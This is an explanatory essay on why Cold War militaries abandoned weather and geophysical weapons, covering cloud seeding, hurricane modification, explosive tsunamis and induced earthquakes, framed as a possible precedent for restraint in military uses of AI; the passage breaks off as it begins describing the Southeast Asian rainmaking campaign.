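# Why Militaries Abandoned Weather and Geophysical Weapons, and What That Says for AI Restraint

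## What weather and geophysical weapons were, and why militaries wanted them

Weather and geophysical weapons are meant to turn natural processes against an enemy, for example by causing rain to wash out a road, drought to spoil a harvest, or a storm or wave to hit a coast. Scientists and military officers in the United States discussed them seriously from the end of the Second World War until the mid-1970s, and many believed the Soviet Union was doing the same. Cloud seeding was the one kind used in war. From 1967 to 1972, US aircraft seeded clouds over Southeast Asia to bog down North Vietnamese supply routes, in a secret campaign best known by the code name Operation Popeye. After the press exposed it, the United States joined the Soviet Union in a treaty against hostile manipulation of the environment, the Environmental Modification Convention (ENMOD). This appears to be a case of restraint,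 meaning a state's decision not to develop, field or use a weapon it could pursue, and so a possible precedent for restraint in military uses of artificial intelligence. How good a precedent it is depends partly on what the weapons could do and how much anyone had wanted them.

An environmental modification technique is a method of changing the Earth, its air, water, crust or living things, or outer space by deliberately manipulating natural processes. The term covers civilian uses, such as clearing fog from an airport runway, and military ones, such as turning the ground to mud. Cloud seeding, the technique with by far the longest record, means releasing particles such as silver iodide into clouds to change how much rain or snow falls. Because farmers and water suppliers also pay for it, cloud seeding is dual-use, meaning it serves both civilian and military purposes. A geophysical weapon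 is a proposed weapon that would set off or steer a natural force such as a storm, tsunami or earthquake. There is no public evidence that any state ever built one that worked.

Most of the outline below comes from two histories: the American Institute of Physics' *Climate Modification Schemes* and the Congressional Research Service's 1978 study for the US Senate, *Weather Modification*.

| Year | Event |
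|---|---|
| 1946 | Researchers at General Electric turn cloud droplets to ice with dry ice, then with silver iodide |
| 1947 | The US military starts Project Cirrus, a five-year series of seeding trials |
| 1953 | Washington sets up an Advisory Committee on Weather Control |
| 1957 | The committee warns that weather could become a major weapon |
| 1967 | Operation Popeye begins |
| 1971 | Hints of the campaign reach the American public |
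| 1972 | Operation Popeye ends |
| 1974 | The public learns the full extent of the campaign |
| 1977 | The United States and 33 other states sign ENMOD, which the UN General Assembly had adopted in 1976 |
| 1978 | ENMOD enters into force |

### From a freezer to Project Cirrus

Militaries were interested in modifying the weather before anyone knew how to do it. At the end of 1945, the mathematician John von Neumann called leading scientists to a meeting in Princeton. According to the American Institute of Physics, they agreed that deliberate weather modification might be possible and could make a great difference in the next war. One possibility was causing a drought to ruin Soviet harvests.

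General Electric's research laboratory in Schenectady, New York, found a method within a year. Vincent Schaefer, who worked there under the Nobel laureate chemist Irving Langmuir, put dry ice (frozen carbon dioxide) into a freezer that held a cloud of supercooled droplets, water still liquid below its normal freezing point. The droplets turned to ice crystals. In November 1946 Schaefer dropped dry ice from an aircraft into a real cloud, and snow fell from the cloud. His colleague Bernard Vonnegut looked for a substance whose crystals resemble ice closely enough to start the same change, and settled on silver iodide, which a simple burner can release as smoke. A small load of cheap material had visibly altered a cloud, and people could easily imagine the effect on a larger scale.

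Within months, the US military had hired all three men and launched Project Cirrus, a classified programme that ran about 250 experiments between 1947 and 1952, according to PIPR's *Secrecy and Geoengineering as a Weapon of War*. Langmuir claimed success in the field. Commercial seeders claimed much more, and people downwind hired lawyers to argue that their rain had been stolen. In *The pathological history of weather and climate modification*, the historian James Fleming describes the episode as a decline from promising discoveries into unsupportable claims, and he blames cold warriors as much as the rainmakers of the American West.

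### Fear of a Soviet lead

By the mid-1950s, the argument for weather weapons was largely about who would get them first. The 1953 advisory committee, led by the retired navy captain and meteorologist Howard Orville, warned in 1957 that weather modification could become a more important weapon than the atom bomb. That same year, Henry Houghton, who chaired the meteorology department at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote, "I shudder to think of the consequences of a prior Russian discovery" of workable weather control (quoted in Cabinet magazine, 2001). Edward Teller, a designer of the hydrogen bomb, described to a Senate subcommittee a scenario in which the Soviet Union changed its own rainfall and, in doing so, reduced America's.

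These statements described what a Soviet lead would mean, but there was little evidence that one was coming. Cabinet reports that US intelligence knew Soviet scientists were experimenting with seeding and dispersing clouds, roughly what General Electric had done a decade before. However, 1957 was also the year the Soviet Union surprised Washington with Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and after that few there were willing to rule out another surprise.

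The first and most important of the early warnings was von Neumann's *Can We Survive Technology?*, published in Fortune in June 1955. It was a forecast, made before the first weather satellite and twelve years before Operation Popeye. Von Neumann did not live to see how it turned out. *Of Historical Note*, from the Institute for Advanced Study, where he was a professor, records that he died in 1957.

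In its original context, the passage is more about climate than rain. Von Neumann accepted that nobody could alter the Sun's output, but he thought people could use carbon dioxide, dust and the colour of ice to change how much sunlight the Earth retains. Dust from the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa stayed in the stratosphere for about three years, and he calculated that it might have cooled the world by six degrees Fahrenheit if it had stayed for fifteen. He thought a microscopic coloured layer over polar ice could melt it, for an investment on the scale of a railway system. He expected intervention in the climate "in a few decades", and he thought even the most constructive schemes would rest on techniques that could also be used for "forms of climatic warfare as yet unimagined".

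He was no more hopeful about stopping it. He thought useful and harmful techniques were too closely related to separate. A state could gain a military advantage by breaking a ban, and an authority strong enough to enforce one worldwide could exist only if states had already settled their quarrels. Once climate control became possible, he wrote, states would exploit it. The arms control scholar Milton Leitenberg reached nearly the opposite view of how weapons arise in *Studies of Military R&D and Weapons Development*, a 1984 set of case studies that includes one on weather modification. According to the Federation of American Scientists' summary of his work, he found "extremely little, if any" technological imperative behind weapons decisions. Governments direct military research by choosing what to fund, he argued, and they can choose otherwise. If von Neumann was right, the end of weather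 weapons probably shows only that states could not make them work, whereas Leitenberg's account allows that states could also have turned down weapons that worked.

### What the weapons were supposed to do

In 1963 Vice Admiral William Raborn, who had run the navy's Polaris missile programme, listed military uses for weather control. A commander might turn a destructive storm towards an enemy fleet, clear fog and cloud ahead of a landing, or create a low overcast to hide troops and ships. On a larger scale, weather control might flood strategic areas, cause drought, or bring a ruinous winter on an enemy country. Crews could already disperse cold fog over airfields, but nobody knew how to steer a hurricane.

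Five years later, *How To Wreck The Environment* (MacDonald, 1968), a chapter in a book of forecasts about future weapons, gave the fullest public statement of the idea. Gordon MacDonald was a geophysicist at the University of California, Los Angeles, and sat on President Johnson's Science Advisory Committee. According to the climate history site All Our Yesterdays, New Scientist had published a shorter version that April, so the argument reached well beyond specialists.

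MacDonald wrote that a single tornado funnel expends about as much energy as fifty kilotons of explosives, that a thunderstorm tower expends about ten times that, and that a moderate Atlantic hurricane may draw more than 1,000 megatons from the sea. No state could supply enough energy to control such systems directly. He argued that geophysical warfare therefore depended on finding instabilities, places where far more energy than usual is stored and a small addition would release it. Supercooled cloud droplets were one such instability, and seeding showed that the method could work in at least that case.

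He then looked for others in the air, the ice, the rock and the sea. Continual cloud seeding over a long stretch of dry land might remove enough moisture to stop rain 1,000 miles downwind, causing years of drought in a neighbouring country. Thin films on the ocean surface, like those developed to reduce evaporation from reservoirs, might reduce the heat reaching a hurricane and, together with selective seeding, help to steer it. Nuclear explosions along the base of the Antarctic ice sheet might start it sliding into the sea. That would send great waves against coasts as far away as the northern hemisphere and then chill the temperate zone; he observed that the logical beneficiary would be a landlocked country on the equator. Timed explosions in the China Sea and the Philippine Sea might set off the San Andreas fault in California. If a slab of continental shelf 1,000 kilometres long, 10 kilometres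 wide and 100 metres deep dropped by 100 metres, it would release about 100 megatons of energy, part of it as a tsunami. He also considered opening a temporary hole in the ozone layer above a target and, in a scheme he himself called far-fetched, using artificially timed lightning to disturb the brain rhythms of whole populations.

Some of MacDonald's arithmetic was loose. He estimated that one megaton would melt about 100 million tons of ice, but the heat needed to melt ice puts the figure nearer 12 million. The larger problem, which he admitted, was that nearly every scheme assumed knowledge that nobody had. Depending on the scheme, an attacker would need a map of the strain along a fault or a working theory of how hurricanes draw heat from the ocean. He wrote that science had not yet identified any instability in ocean currents that someone might easily manipulate. He estimated that these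 developments would take ten to fifty years.

MacDonald thought the most distinctive feature of such weapons was that an attacker could deny using them. Storms, floods and droughts happen anyway, so a state could wage a "secret war" for years while its victims blamed nature. (He made an exception of the San Andreas attack, which he doubted anyone could pass off as natural.) But by his own account the effects of seeding showed up only in statistics, so an attacker who hid in the normal variation of the weather would also struggle to tell whether the attack had done anything. MacDonald did not pursue this drawback. Innocent states could also come under suspicion. The Congressional Research Service warned in 1978 that the mere belief that such techniques were available could raise international tension, because any natural drought might then look like an enemy's work.

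Despite the chapter's title, MacDonald expected rainmaking to have "limited value in classical tactical situations". He also thought environmental modification was highly unlikely to attract anyone as a weapon in open war soon, because states already had very effective means of destruction. He wrote that one could imagine field commanders calling for rain to impede ground operations. American crews had been trying to do this over Southeast Asia since the previous year.

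His closing page also repeats several of von Neumann's sentences almost word for word, without naming him there, including the thought that control of the environment would make present nuclear entanglements seem simple. Counting the distinguished scientists who raised the alarm between 1955 and 1968 therefore overstates the number of independent warnings, because some of them repeated von Neumann's judgement.

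### The money

Weather modification received modest public funding for something that might matter more than the atom bomb. By the early 1970s the federal government was spending more than $20 million a year on research into it. Secret spending is harder to estimate, but the American Institute of Physics describes "significant funds" going to research on climatological warfare from the early Cold War onwards, much of it out of public view.

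Congress also gave weather modification much more attention than money. The Congressional Research Service counted 110 bills on the subject introduced between 1947 and 1978, six of which became law. Official studies repeatedly recommended more research funding than the government then provided.

The people who set budgets may not have believed the warnings. They may also have agreed with von Neumann that prediction was the main difficulty and that the sensible purchase was better meteorology and faster computers, which the armed forces wanted anyway for forecasting. In either case, the unclassified spending shows no sign that a military service had built its plans around weather weapons or that an industry depended on them. A government that later chose to give them up would have faced few domestic opponents.

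### What the Soviet Union was doing

Soviet engineers did publish enormous designs for changing the climate, though these had civil aims. An old Russian scheme, revived in the early 1950s, would have diverted Siberian rivers from the Arctic Ocean to irrigate the dry soils of Central Asia. A proposal from around 1956 was to dam the Bering Strait, between Siberia and Alaska, and pump Arctic water into the Pacific. Warm Atlantic water would replace it, which was meant to eliminate the ice pack, let ships cross the Arctic Ocean and make Siberia milder. John F. Kennedy, then running for president, thought the dam worth exploring as a joint project. From about 1961, the climatologist Mikhail Budyko and others discussed spreading soot on Arctic snow so that it would absorb more sunlight and melt.

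According to the American Institute of Physics, Soviet scientists also supplied much of the criticism. Less fresh river water would leave the surface of the Arctic Ocean saltier and slower to freeze, and O. A. Drozdov, who checked old weather records from years with little ice, reported serious changes in rain and snowfall. Budyko advised against interventions such as the Bering dam because nobody could predict their effects. The Soviet programme that went into regular operation was much more modest. The Congressional Research Service found that it mainly protected crops from hail, over about five million hectares in 1976, the largest such effort in the world.

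None of this amounts to a Soviet weapons programme, and no public evidence has established that one existed. The closest evidence is a statement by the American Institute of Physics that the Soviet government knew that cooling a region with sulphate particles could serve as a geopolitical weapon, and funded a very large study of the possibilities under Budyko. Budyko said publicly that no state should attempt such a project without the consent of every country concerned. The lack of evidence is some reason to doubt that a programme existed, but a weaker one than it would be in a country with a free press and an inquisitive legislature. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the United Nations report for which Leitenberg wrote his case studies was never published because a Soviet official wanted its references to the USSR removed.

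American officials nonetheless found the Soviet schemes useful. Around 1970 a group at the RAND Corporation, a defence think tank, was running a computer model of the climate with money from the civilian National Science Foundation. Opponents of the Vietnam War were then attacking anything that seemed militaristic, and the foundation stopped funding work with open military connections. RAND turned to the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which needed projects to justify its lavish spending on a supercomputer, the ILLIAC. The threat of Soviet climate engineering gave both RAND and ARPA a plausible rationale. ARPA gave the project millions of dollars, classified it as secret and code-named it Nile Blue.

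Nile Blue paid for large computer studies and some research on ancient climates. According to the American Institute of Physics, it found nothing of obvious military significance, though other climate scientists valued the results. Within a few years the science foundation had taken over the funding again and the work had moved to a university in Oregon, where it contributed to research on global warming. The project is weak evidence of military demand, because it began with a research group short of money and an agency with an underused computer, and the Soviet threat made the grant defensible.

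### The explanations, and the AI capabilities

There are three competing explanations for why militaries abandoned these weapons. The weapons worked poorly, so armed forces lost little by dropping them. Journalists and members of Congress exposed Operation Popeye, and the exposure made rainmaking a political liability. Governments then banned the hostile use of such techniques through ENMOD. All three happened, in that order, but the order alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

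As of December 2026, the same three pressures could apply to four military capabilities of AI. Autonomous weapons, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. AI in nuclear command helps to detect an attack, advise leaders or pass on their orders. AI for cyberattack finds and exploits flaws in an opponent's computer systems. The fourth capability is helping to make biological weapons, from designing a pathogen to solving the practical problems of producing it.

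## What can and cannot be done to weather, seas and faults

The weapons said to have worked poorly had very different results. Cloud seeding does change clouds, and researchers can now observe this on radar, but it adds little rain or snow. Nobody has shown that seeding weakens or steers a hurricane. Explosives make waves, but the waves are poorly suited to attacking a coast. People have caused earthquakes by pumping fluid underground, but they could not have chosen the day or the size. Most of the physical reasons for these failures apply as much now as they did in 1970.

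### How a seeded cloud makes snow

Above about −38°C, a supercooled droplet freezes only with the help of a particle called an ice nucleus, on whose surface a crystal can start to form. These particles are scarce in clouds warmer than about −10°C, so a winter cloud may hold plenty of supercooled water and hardly any ice. Because the droplets are too light to fall, the cloud can drift over a mountain range without snowing.

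Silver iodide supplies the missing nuclei on which ice crystals form. The crystals grow because ice holds its molecules more tightly than liquid water does, so air that is saturated for a droplet is more than saturated for a crystal. As vapour settles on the ice, the air dries slightly and the droplets evaporate, which supplies more vapour to the crystals. Within minutes the crystals are heavy enough to fall, and they reach the ground as snow, or as rain if they melt on the way.

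Swiss researchers studied the early steps of cloud seeding inside natural clouds. *Repurposing weather modification for cloud research showcased by ice crystal growth* (Ramelli, Henneberger and colleagues, 2024) describes flights in January 2023 in which a drone burned a silver iodide flare for five minutes in low cloud at −5.2°C, two or three kilometres upwind of a balloon carrying instruments. Before the plume arrived, the cloud held a few hundred droplets per cubic centimetre and almost no ice. Inside the plume, the instruments counted up to 2,000 ice crystals per litre, and in places no liquid remained. After about nine minutes, the longest crystals measured 0.8 millimetres. Crowded crystals grew more slowly because they shared the same vapour, so more silver iodide does not necessarily produce more snow. Once the plume had passed, the cloud returned to its previous state.

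Freezing also releases heat, which warms the air and makes it rise. Ramelli and colleagues list the resulting updrafts among the reasons the seeded region spread vertically. The effect was slight in their thin winter cloud, where freezing all the liquid would by itself warm the air by less than a tenth of a degree. A summer thundercloud may hold ten times as much liquid, and seeders hoped the extra lift would make such a cloud grow taller and draw in more moist air from below. That would have multiplied the rain, whereas ordinary seeding only collects water already in the cloud. The main American test of the idea, the Florida Area Cumulus Experiment, failed to demonstrate a benefit, according to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's *30th Anniversary of Project STORMFURY evaluation article*.

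None of these steps adds water. In clear, dry air silver iodide has no droplets to act on, and any crystal that did form would evaporate. Even a suitable cloud holds little water. The Swiss cloud contained at most a quarter of a gram of liquid per cubic metre, so a layer one kilometre thick would produce at most a quarter of a millimetre of rain if all its liquid fell. For ten millimetres to fall, rising air must keep bringing in moisture and condensing it, which seeding does not do. Seeding is therefore least useful in a drought, when suitable clouds are fewest. The same limit would have hindered any attempt to flood an enemy in the dry season.

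Cloud seeding usually targets winter clouds that form as air rises over mountains, or the heaped clouds of warm weather, including thunderstorms. Crews seed some of the warm-weather clouds with salt, which attracts water and helps droplets merge without freezing. The World Meteorological Organization considers the chain of events after seeding reasonably well understood for the winter mountain clouds. It still sees substantial uncertainties for warm-weather clouds, which include the monsoon clouds that American crews seeded over Southeast Asia.

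### How much extra falls

In 1978 the Congressional Research Service reported that several long-running projects suggested cloud seeding had produced 10 to 15 per cent more rain or snow than would have fallen naturally. It considered only one use of seeding routine, the clearing of cold fog. In reports from the same decade, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, described efforts to increase rainfall as disappointing. GAO's *Cloud Seeding Technology* (2024) gives a wider range of estimates for the added precipitation, from 0 to 20 per cent.

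Two evaluations found average increases of 3 per cent, near the lower end of that range. One was a randomised trial in Wyoming that covered 118 cases, and its result was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The other covered North Dakota's programme from 1977 to 2018 and found no conclusive effect in seven of its nine comparisons. *Glaciogenic Seeding of Cold-Season Orographic Clouds to Enhance Precipitation* (Geerts and Rauber, 2022), which GAO cites, notes that reports often quote gains of 5 to 15 per cent and rarely mention the statistical uncertainty. Percentages can also make seeding look more effective than it is when a storm would have produced little precipitation anyway. Adding 0.2 inches to a storm that would have produced 0.1 is a 200 per cent increase, while adding the same amount to a one-inch storm is a 20 per cent increase.

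The effect of cloud seeding is hard to detect because rainfall naturally varies a great deal. The number of storms a trial needs grows with the square of the ratio of natural variation to the effect. Suppose rainfall still varies by about 30 per cent from storm to storm after researchers have corrected for everything they can measure, and seeding adds 3 per cent. A trial would then need roughly 1,600 seeded storms and 1,600 unseeded ones to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect. Few research programmes could run a trial that long, and it would take too long for any military campaign.

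A 2017 field study in Idaho, known as SNOWIE, looked for snow that could be traced directly to seeding. An aircraft released silver iodide along tracks about 50 kilometres long, at right angles to the wind, and radar then showed matching lines of snow moving downwind where there had been little or none. *Precipitation formation from orographic cloud seeding* (2018) documented this sequence but left open how effective seeding is. Friedrich, Ikeda and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying snowfall from orographic cloud seeding*, then calculated how much snow from seeding had fallen on three of the days.

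| Day in January 2017 | Seeding time | Estimated water produced | Area | Average depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19th | 20 minutes | 123,000 m³ | 2,327 km² | 0.05 mm |
| 20th | 86 minutes | 241,000 m³ | 1,838 km² | 0.13 mm |
| 31st | 24 minutes | 340,000 m³ | 2,410 km² | 0.14 mm |

The last column is volume divided by area. The gain at individual snow gauges was between 0.05 and 0.3 millimetres, though on 31 January one of two gauges at the same site showed no noticeable rise as the seeded snow passed over. The volumes depend on how one converts radar echoes into snowfall, which could shift them by nearly half in either direction, and in one case by more. Friedrich and colleagues chose periods when natural snowfall was light or absent because they could not otherwise isolate the seeded lines. Their results are good evidence that seeding can make snow, but weaker evidence of how much it adds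 to a heavy storm.

For a water company, 340,000 cubic metres of water from 24 minutes of flying may well be worth buying. But Route Fifty's *Cloud Seeding Might Not Be as Promising as Drought-troubled States Hope* (2022) describes a 2015 study of the Wyoming mountains which found that conditions suited seeding only about a quarter of the time between November and April, and that seeding would probably increase the season's snowpack by no more than 1.5 per cent. An army trying to block a road needs a large effect in a chosen week, and a gain of that size would be too small to notice amid normal weekly variation in the weather.

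### The energy in a storm

If coaxing clouds yields so little, an obvious alternative is to use force. Simple arithmetic shows the difficulty. A kilogram of water vapour releases about 2.5 million joules when it condenses. Ten millimetres of rain over 1,000 square kilometres, an area somewhat smaller than Greater London, amounts to 10 million cubic metres of water, or 10^10 kilograms. The heat released is therefore:

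10^10 kg × 2.5 × 10^6 J/kg = 2.5 × 10^16 J

A megaton of TNT is about 4.2 × 10^15 joules, so one wet day over a large city involves roughly six megatons of energy.

Landsea's *How much energy does a hurricane release?* calculates the heat released by a hurricane from an average rainfall of 1.5 centimetres a day within a circle of radius 665 kilometres. Condensing that much water, about 2.1 × 10^13 kilograms, releases 5.2 × 10^19 joules a day, equivalent to about 12,000 megatons of TNT. Goldenberg and Willoughby's *Why don't we try to destroy tropical cyclones by nuking them?* gives a lower figure, equivalent to 1,000 to 4,000 megatons a day.

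Kerry Emanuel, a hurricane specialist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks such comparisons mislead. He points out in *The power of a hurricane* that most of this heat goes into lifting air. He estimates that the winds of an average Atlantic hurricane dissipate about 3 × 10^12 watts, or around 60 megatons a day. Landsea estimates the wind power at about half that, one four-hundredth of the storm's heat release. The correction matters because a nuclear power could produce 60 megatons. The Soviet Union exploded a single bomb of about 50 megatons in 1961.

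The amount of energy needed does not by itself rule out a brute-force attack on a hurricane, but a bomb's energy is not in a useful form. A hurricane's central pressure is low because there is less air above the surface, and an explosion's shock wave passes within moments without adding any. Goldenberg and Willoughby calculate that weakening a hurricane from Category 5, the strongest, to Category 2 would mean adding about half a ton of air over every square metre of the eye. For an eye 20 kilometres in radius, that is more than half a billion tons. The storm would also carry the bomb's fallout towards land.

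The remaining option is to exploit the kind of instability MacDonald was looking for, as cloud seeding does. On 19 January 2017, a few flares over Idaho, a load that a light aircraft could carry, led to the freezing of about 120 million kilograms of water. The freezing released around 4 × 10^13 joules, equivalent to ten kilotons of TNT, but produced snow containing an average of only 0.05 millimetres of water. Even a large release of energy can be harmless if the attacker cannot control where it goes.

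### Why a trigger is hard to aim

An attacker who triggers a natural process doesn't have to supply most of its energy, but needs information that is hard to get. The attacker has to find a system close to a tipping point, work out which push will tip it, and forecast what it will do afterwards. This is fairly easy for a cold cloud over a mountain, because the seeding aircraft can measure the supercooled water, the ice crystals fall within an hour or two, and the wind can be used to estimate where they will land. For a hurricane or a drought, the forecast has to cover days or months.

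Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, showed in 1963 why that is so difficult. Using three simple equations for a heated fluid, he found that two nearly identical starting points soon led to entirely different outcomes. This is what scientists mean by chaos: the rules contain no randomness, but small differences grow until they dominate. If an error doubles every T days, the time it takes to grow from a starting size e to a harmful size E is:

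t = T × log2(E/e)

If forecast errors double every two days, measuring the atmosphere ten times more accurately would extend useful forecasts by only about a week. The gain is smaller in practice because errors in small features such as thunderstorms double within hours and then spread to larger ones. Meteorologists usually put the limit for forecasting a particular day's weather at about two weeks.

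This sensitivity has led some people to think that a small weapon might change next week's weather, but the atmosphere also magnifies every disturbance the attacker has failed to measure. An early push has time to grow, but nobody can predict where its effect will end up. Pushing only a few hours beforehand makes the effect easier to aim, but the push has to be correspondingly stronger because it has little time to grow. Coble (1997), a US Air Force weather officer, wanted the military to reconsider weather modification, yet even he avoided the term "weather control" in *Benign Weather Modification* because the atmosphere's feedbacks make consequences too uncertain.

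Intervening before a hurricane forms would also be difficult. About 80 weak tropical disturbances form over the Atlantic each year, and about five become hurricanes. Goldenberg and Willoughby write that there is no way to tell in advance which ones will. Forecasters have since begun publishing the odds for each disturbance up to seven days ahead, but odds are of limited use to an attacker who needs a particular storm to reach a particular coast. Even at a tenth of a hurricane's output, a young disturbance would release 100 megatons or more of heat a day.

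### Project Stormfury

The United States tried to change hurricanes to protect its own coasts. In October 1947 a Project Cirrus aircraft dropped dry ice into a hurricane off the south-eastern coast, and the storm turned and struck near Savannah, Georgia. Langmuir believed the seeding had turned it, but meteorologists who later reconstructed the track concluded that the turn had begun before the drop.

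Project Stormfury, which ran from 1962 to 1983, was based on a more careful hypothesis. A hurricane's strongest winds blow in the eyewall, the ring of thunderstorms around its calm centre. Aircraft would seed the clouds just outside this ring with silver iodide. Supercooled water in them would freeze and release heat, and the clouds would grow and draw in the moist air that had fed the old eyewall. A new ring would then form further out with slower winds, much as a spinning skater slows down by stretching out their arms. If the air kept all its angular momentum, widening the ring from 30 to 35 kilometres would cut the wind speed by about 14 per cent. Even a 10 per cent cut would have been worthwhile, because the power of wind rises with the cube of its speed and would therefore fall by more than a quarter.

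Crews seeded four hurricanes on eight days. According to NOAA, the winds fell by 10 to 30 per cent on four of those days, and the researchers attributed the lack of response on the other four to faulty seeding or poorly chosen clouds. Explaining the failures this way made it very hard for any storm to count against the hypothesis that seeding weakens hurricanes.

More trials might have settled the matter, but the project could not carry them out. Safety restrictions ruled out most Atlantic storms. The Congressional Research Service records that the United States tried to move the work to the western Pacific, where typhoons are common, but could not reach agreement with Japan or China, although the Philippines was in favour. The National Weather Service's *Almost Science Fiction* says proof would have taken several hundred experiments. The project would have needed well over a thousand years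 to run that many at its rate of four hurricanes in two decades.

Measurements from unseeded storms eventually discredited the hypothesis. According to NOAA's summary of a 1985 evaluation by four of its scientists, hurricanes contained a great deal of natural ice and very little supercooled water, so silver iodide had almost nothing to freeze. The most intense hurricanes also often replaced their eyewalls, with the same fall in wind speed that the researchers had credited to seeding, so the successes of the 1960s could all have been natural.

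Stormfury tested a way of weakening hurricanes, so its failure does not directly prove that nobody could strengthen or steer one, though it does rule out the best-developed mechanism for doing either. The project also brought suspicion on the United States after Hurricane Fifi devastated Honduras in 1974, when some people blamed the damage on an American attempt to tame the storm. American officials answered that Stormfury had not seeded a hurricane since 1971, but they had no physical measurement that could settle the question.

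### Waves from explosives

In 1944 and early 1945, New Zealand secretly tested whether explosives set off in the water could create a tsunami. Thomas Leech, an engineering professor in Auckland, led the programme, called Project Seal, with American support. A naval officer had noticed that blasting coral reefs sometimes raised surprisingly large waves. Leech's team set off about 3,700 charges, most of them small, and many off the Whangaparāoa Peninsula north of Auckland.

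Single explosions produced disappointing waves. The team had more success with lines of charges, set at carefully chosen depths and fired so that their waves reinforced one another. They estimated that about 2,000 tonnes of explosive, in a line some eight kilometres offshore, might produce waves of ten metres or more. Nobody tried it at full scale, and the project closed before the war ended.

The main difficulty in making a tsunami with explosives is that the waves are too short. An earthquake makes a tsunami by shifting a stretch of seabed that may be hundreds of kilometres long, which moves the whole depth of water above it. The resulting wave is so long that it crosses an ocean with little loss. An explosion pushes aside a patch of water perhaps a few hundred metres across. Its waves are short, spread in every direction, and lose height quickly. In 1946 the United States exploded a 23-kiloton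 atomic bomb under water at Bikini Atoll. The first wave was almost 30 metres high about 300 metres from the blast, but the breakers on the beach, less than six kilometres away, were under five metres. Larger explosions make longer waves, but where the continental shelf is wide and shallow, these lose much of their energy by breaking far from shore.

Project Seal estimated that the weapon would need 2,000 tonnes of explosive laid in a precise line eight kilometres off the hostile beach. There is also a more practical reason to drop the idea, because a navy able to do that could do more damage by firing the explosive at the beach.

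MacDonald's variant, in which explosives start an underwater landslide, avoids the problem of wave shape because the falling slope would move a large volume of water. The attacker would need a slope already close to collapse, a detailed survey to find it, and some confidence that the wave would not damage friendly coasts. A failed attempt would teach the attacker almost nothing, and underwater microphones could detect the explosion thousands of kilometres away.

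### Earthquakes that people have caused

Pumping fluid underground can trigger earthquakes on faults, as the US Army discovered by accident. In 1962 it began pumping waste water from chemical weapons production down a well more than 3,600 metres deep at the Rocky Mountain Arsenal near Denver. Small earthquakes soon followed in an area where they had been rare. The Army stopped pumping in 1966, but the largest shocks, with magnitudes around 5, came in 1967.

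Friction explains the link. Two sides of a fault stay locked as long as the stress pushing them past each other is smaller than the friction between them, which is roughly:

friction = μ × (σ − p)

Here μ is the coefficient of friction, σ is the stress clamping the fault shut, and p is the pressure of fluid in the rock. Pumping raises p, which lowers the friction, so a fault already close to slipping can slip. Between 1969 and 1973 the US Geological Survey tested this in an oilfield at Rangely, Colorado. Earthquakes became frequent when its scientists raised the fluid pressure above a threshold they had calculated, and almost stopped when they lowered the pressure again.

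Rangely is probably the closest anyone has come to controlling a geophysical hazard, but the scientists there had wells reaching the fault, instruments all around it, measurements of the stress, and years to work. An attacker would need most of that inside enemy territory. The delay at Denver shows that the operator has little control over timing, and the size of the earthquake depends on how much of the fault is ready to slip, which nobody can measure well. In 2017 a geothermal project at Pohang in South Korea set off an earthquake of about magnitude 5.5 that injured dozens of people, damaged many buildings, and surprised the project's engineers. By the standard formula for energy in seismic waves, an earthquake of that size radiates the equivalent of about three kilotons of TNT. A magnitude 8 earthquake radiates more than 5,000 times as much, and no known injection has caused anything close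 to one.

Nuclear explosions have done no better at triggering earthquakes. In 1971 the United States exploded a bomb of about five megatons beneath Amchitka, an island in the seismically active Aleutian chain, despite public fears that it would cause a great earthquake and a tsunami. Many small aftershocks followed near the site, but there was no great earthquake or tsunami. One test cannot rule out that a blast could trigger a fault already on the edge of failure, but it suggests that MacDonald's plan to set off the San Andreas fault with explosions on the far side of the Pacific was fanciful. The Amchitka bomb was much closer to a fault system at least as active, and it failed to set it off.

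### Computed disturbances

The most serious recent attempt to revive weather control tries to exploit chaos. Ross Hoffman, an American atmospheric scientist, proposed around 2002 that a computer could search for the smallest change in today's atmosphere that would produce a chosen result later. He tried the method on a simulation of Hurricane Iniki, which struck the Hawaiian island of Kauai in 1992, and found changes that moved the simulated storm away from the island. Most of the temperature changes were tenths of a degree, but they extended across a large region.

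Even small changes of this sort take a lot of energy. Warming a layer of air one kilometre deep and 1,000 kilometres on each side by a tenth of a degree takes about 1.2 × 10^17 joules, or nearly 30 megatons of TNT. Forecasters may be able to calculate the right change by computer without having the means to make it. Hoffman speculated about heating the air with beams from satellites, but no satellites exist that could do this on anything like that scale.

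Japanese researchers have since worked on using smaller, repeated pushes. In 2022 Takemasa Miyoshi and Qiwen Sun took Lorenz's three equations, whose solutions swing unpredictably between two regions, and kept the system in one region with tiny nudges, each based on a fresh forecast. Toshiyuki Ohtsuka and colleagues later computed changes in temperature and humidity that redistributed the rain from a simulated storm. Japan's government supports such work under a programme that aims to reduce the damage from extreme weather by 2050. GAO reported in December 2024 that Japan and Australia were studying whether tropical cyclones could be suppressed. A researcher who advises the Australian effort said it was still years away from field measurements. GAO found no current American programme of this kind.

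Machine learning makes the search for disturbances faster, and may extend the forecasts behind it. The European weather centre began running a machine-learning model alongside its physics-based one in 2025. The same year, Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim at the University of Washington used another such model to find the starting conditions that would have given the best forecasts. Some of those forecasts stayed useful for more than 30 days, so the two-week limit may be less firm than meteorologists had thought. But the researchers found those conditions from observations of the later weather, which an attacker would not have. Tobias Selz and George Craig found in 2023 that a leading machine-learning model failed to reproduce the rapid growth of very small errors. A model with that fault could make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is, and would be a poor guide to the effect of a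 very small push.

So far, this research does not change the conclusion about weather weapons, though it is a better reason to revisit that conclusion than anything in MacDonald's chapter. A protective programme and an attacker would use nearly the same calculations, but the attacker's task is harder. An attacker has to bring the storm to a particular place without being seen, yet repeated nudges require continual measurements of the storm and a fleet to deliver them over several days, probably in view of satellites. A government protecting its own coast can gather those measurements openly and count any weakening as a success.

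## The rainmaking campaign in Southeast Asia, 1966 to 1972

During the Vietnam War, North Vietnam sent troops and supplies south along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, a network of roads and paths that ran largely through eastern Laos. According to Geographical Imaginations' *Popeye the Weatherman*, trucks could use about 3,500 kilometres of it, and 40,000 to 50,000 engineers, drivers and labourers kept it working. The trail seemed to suit cloud seeding because most of its roads were dirt, and the south-west monsoon made them almost impassable from May to September. American bombing had failed to close the trail by 1966, so Pentagon officials proposed to make the rainy season longer.

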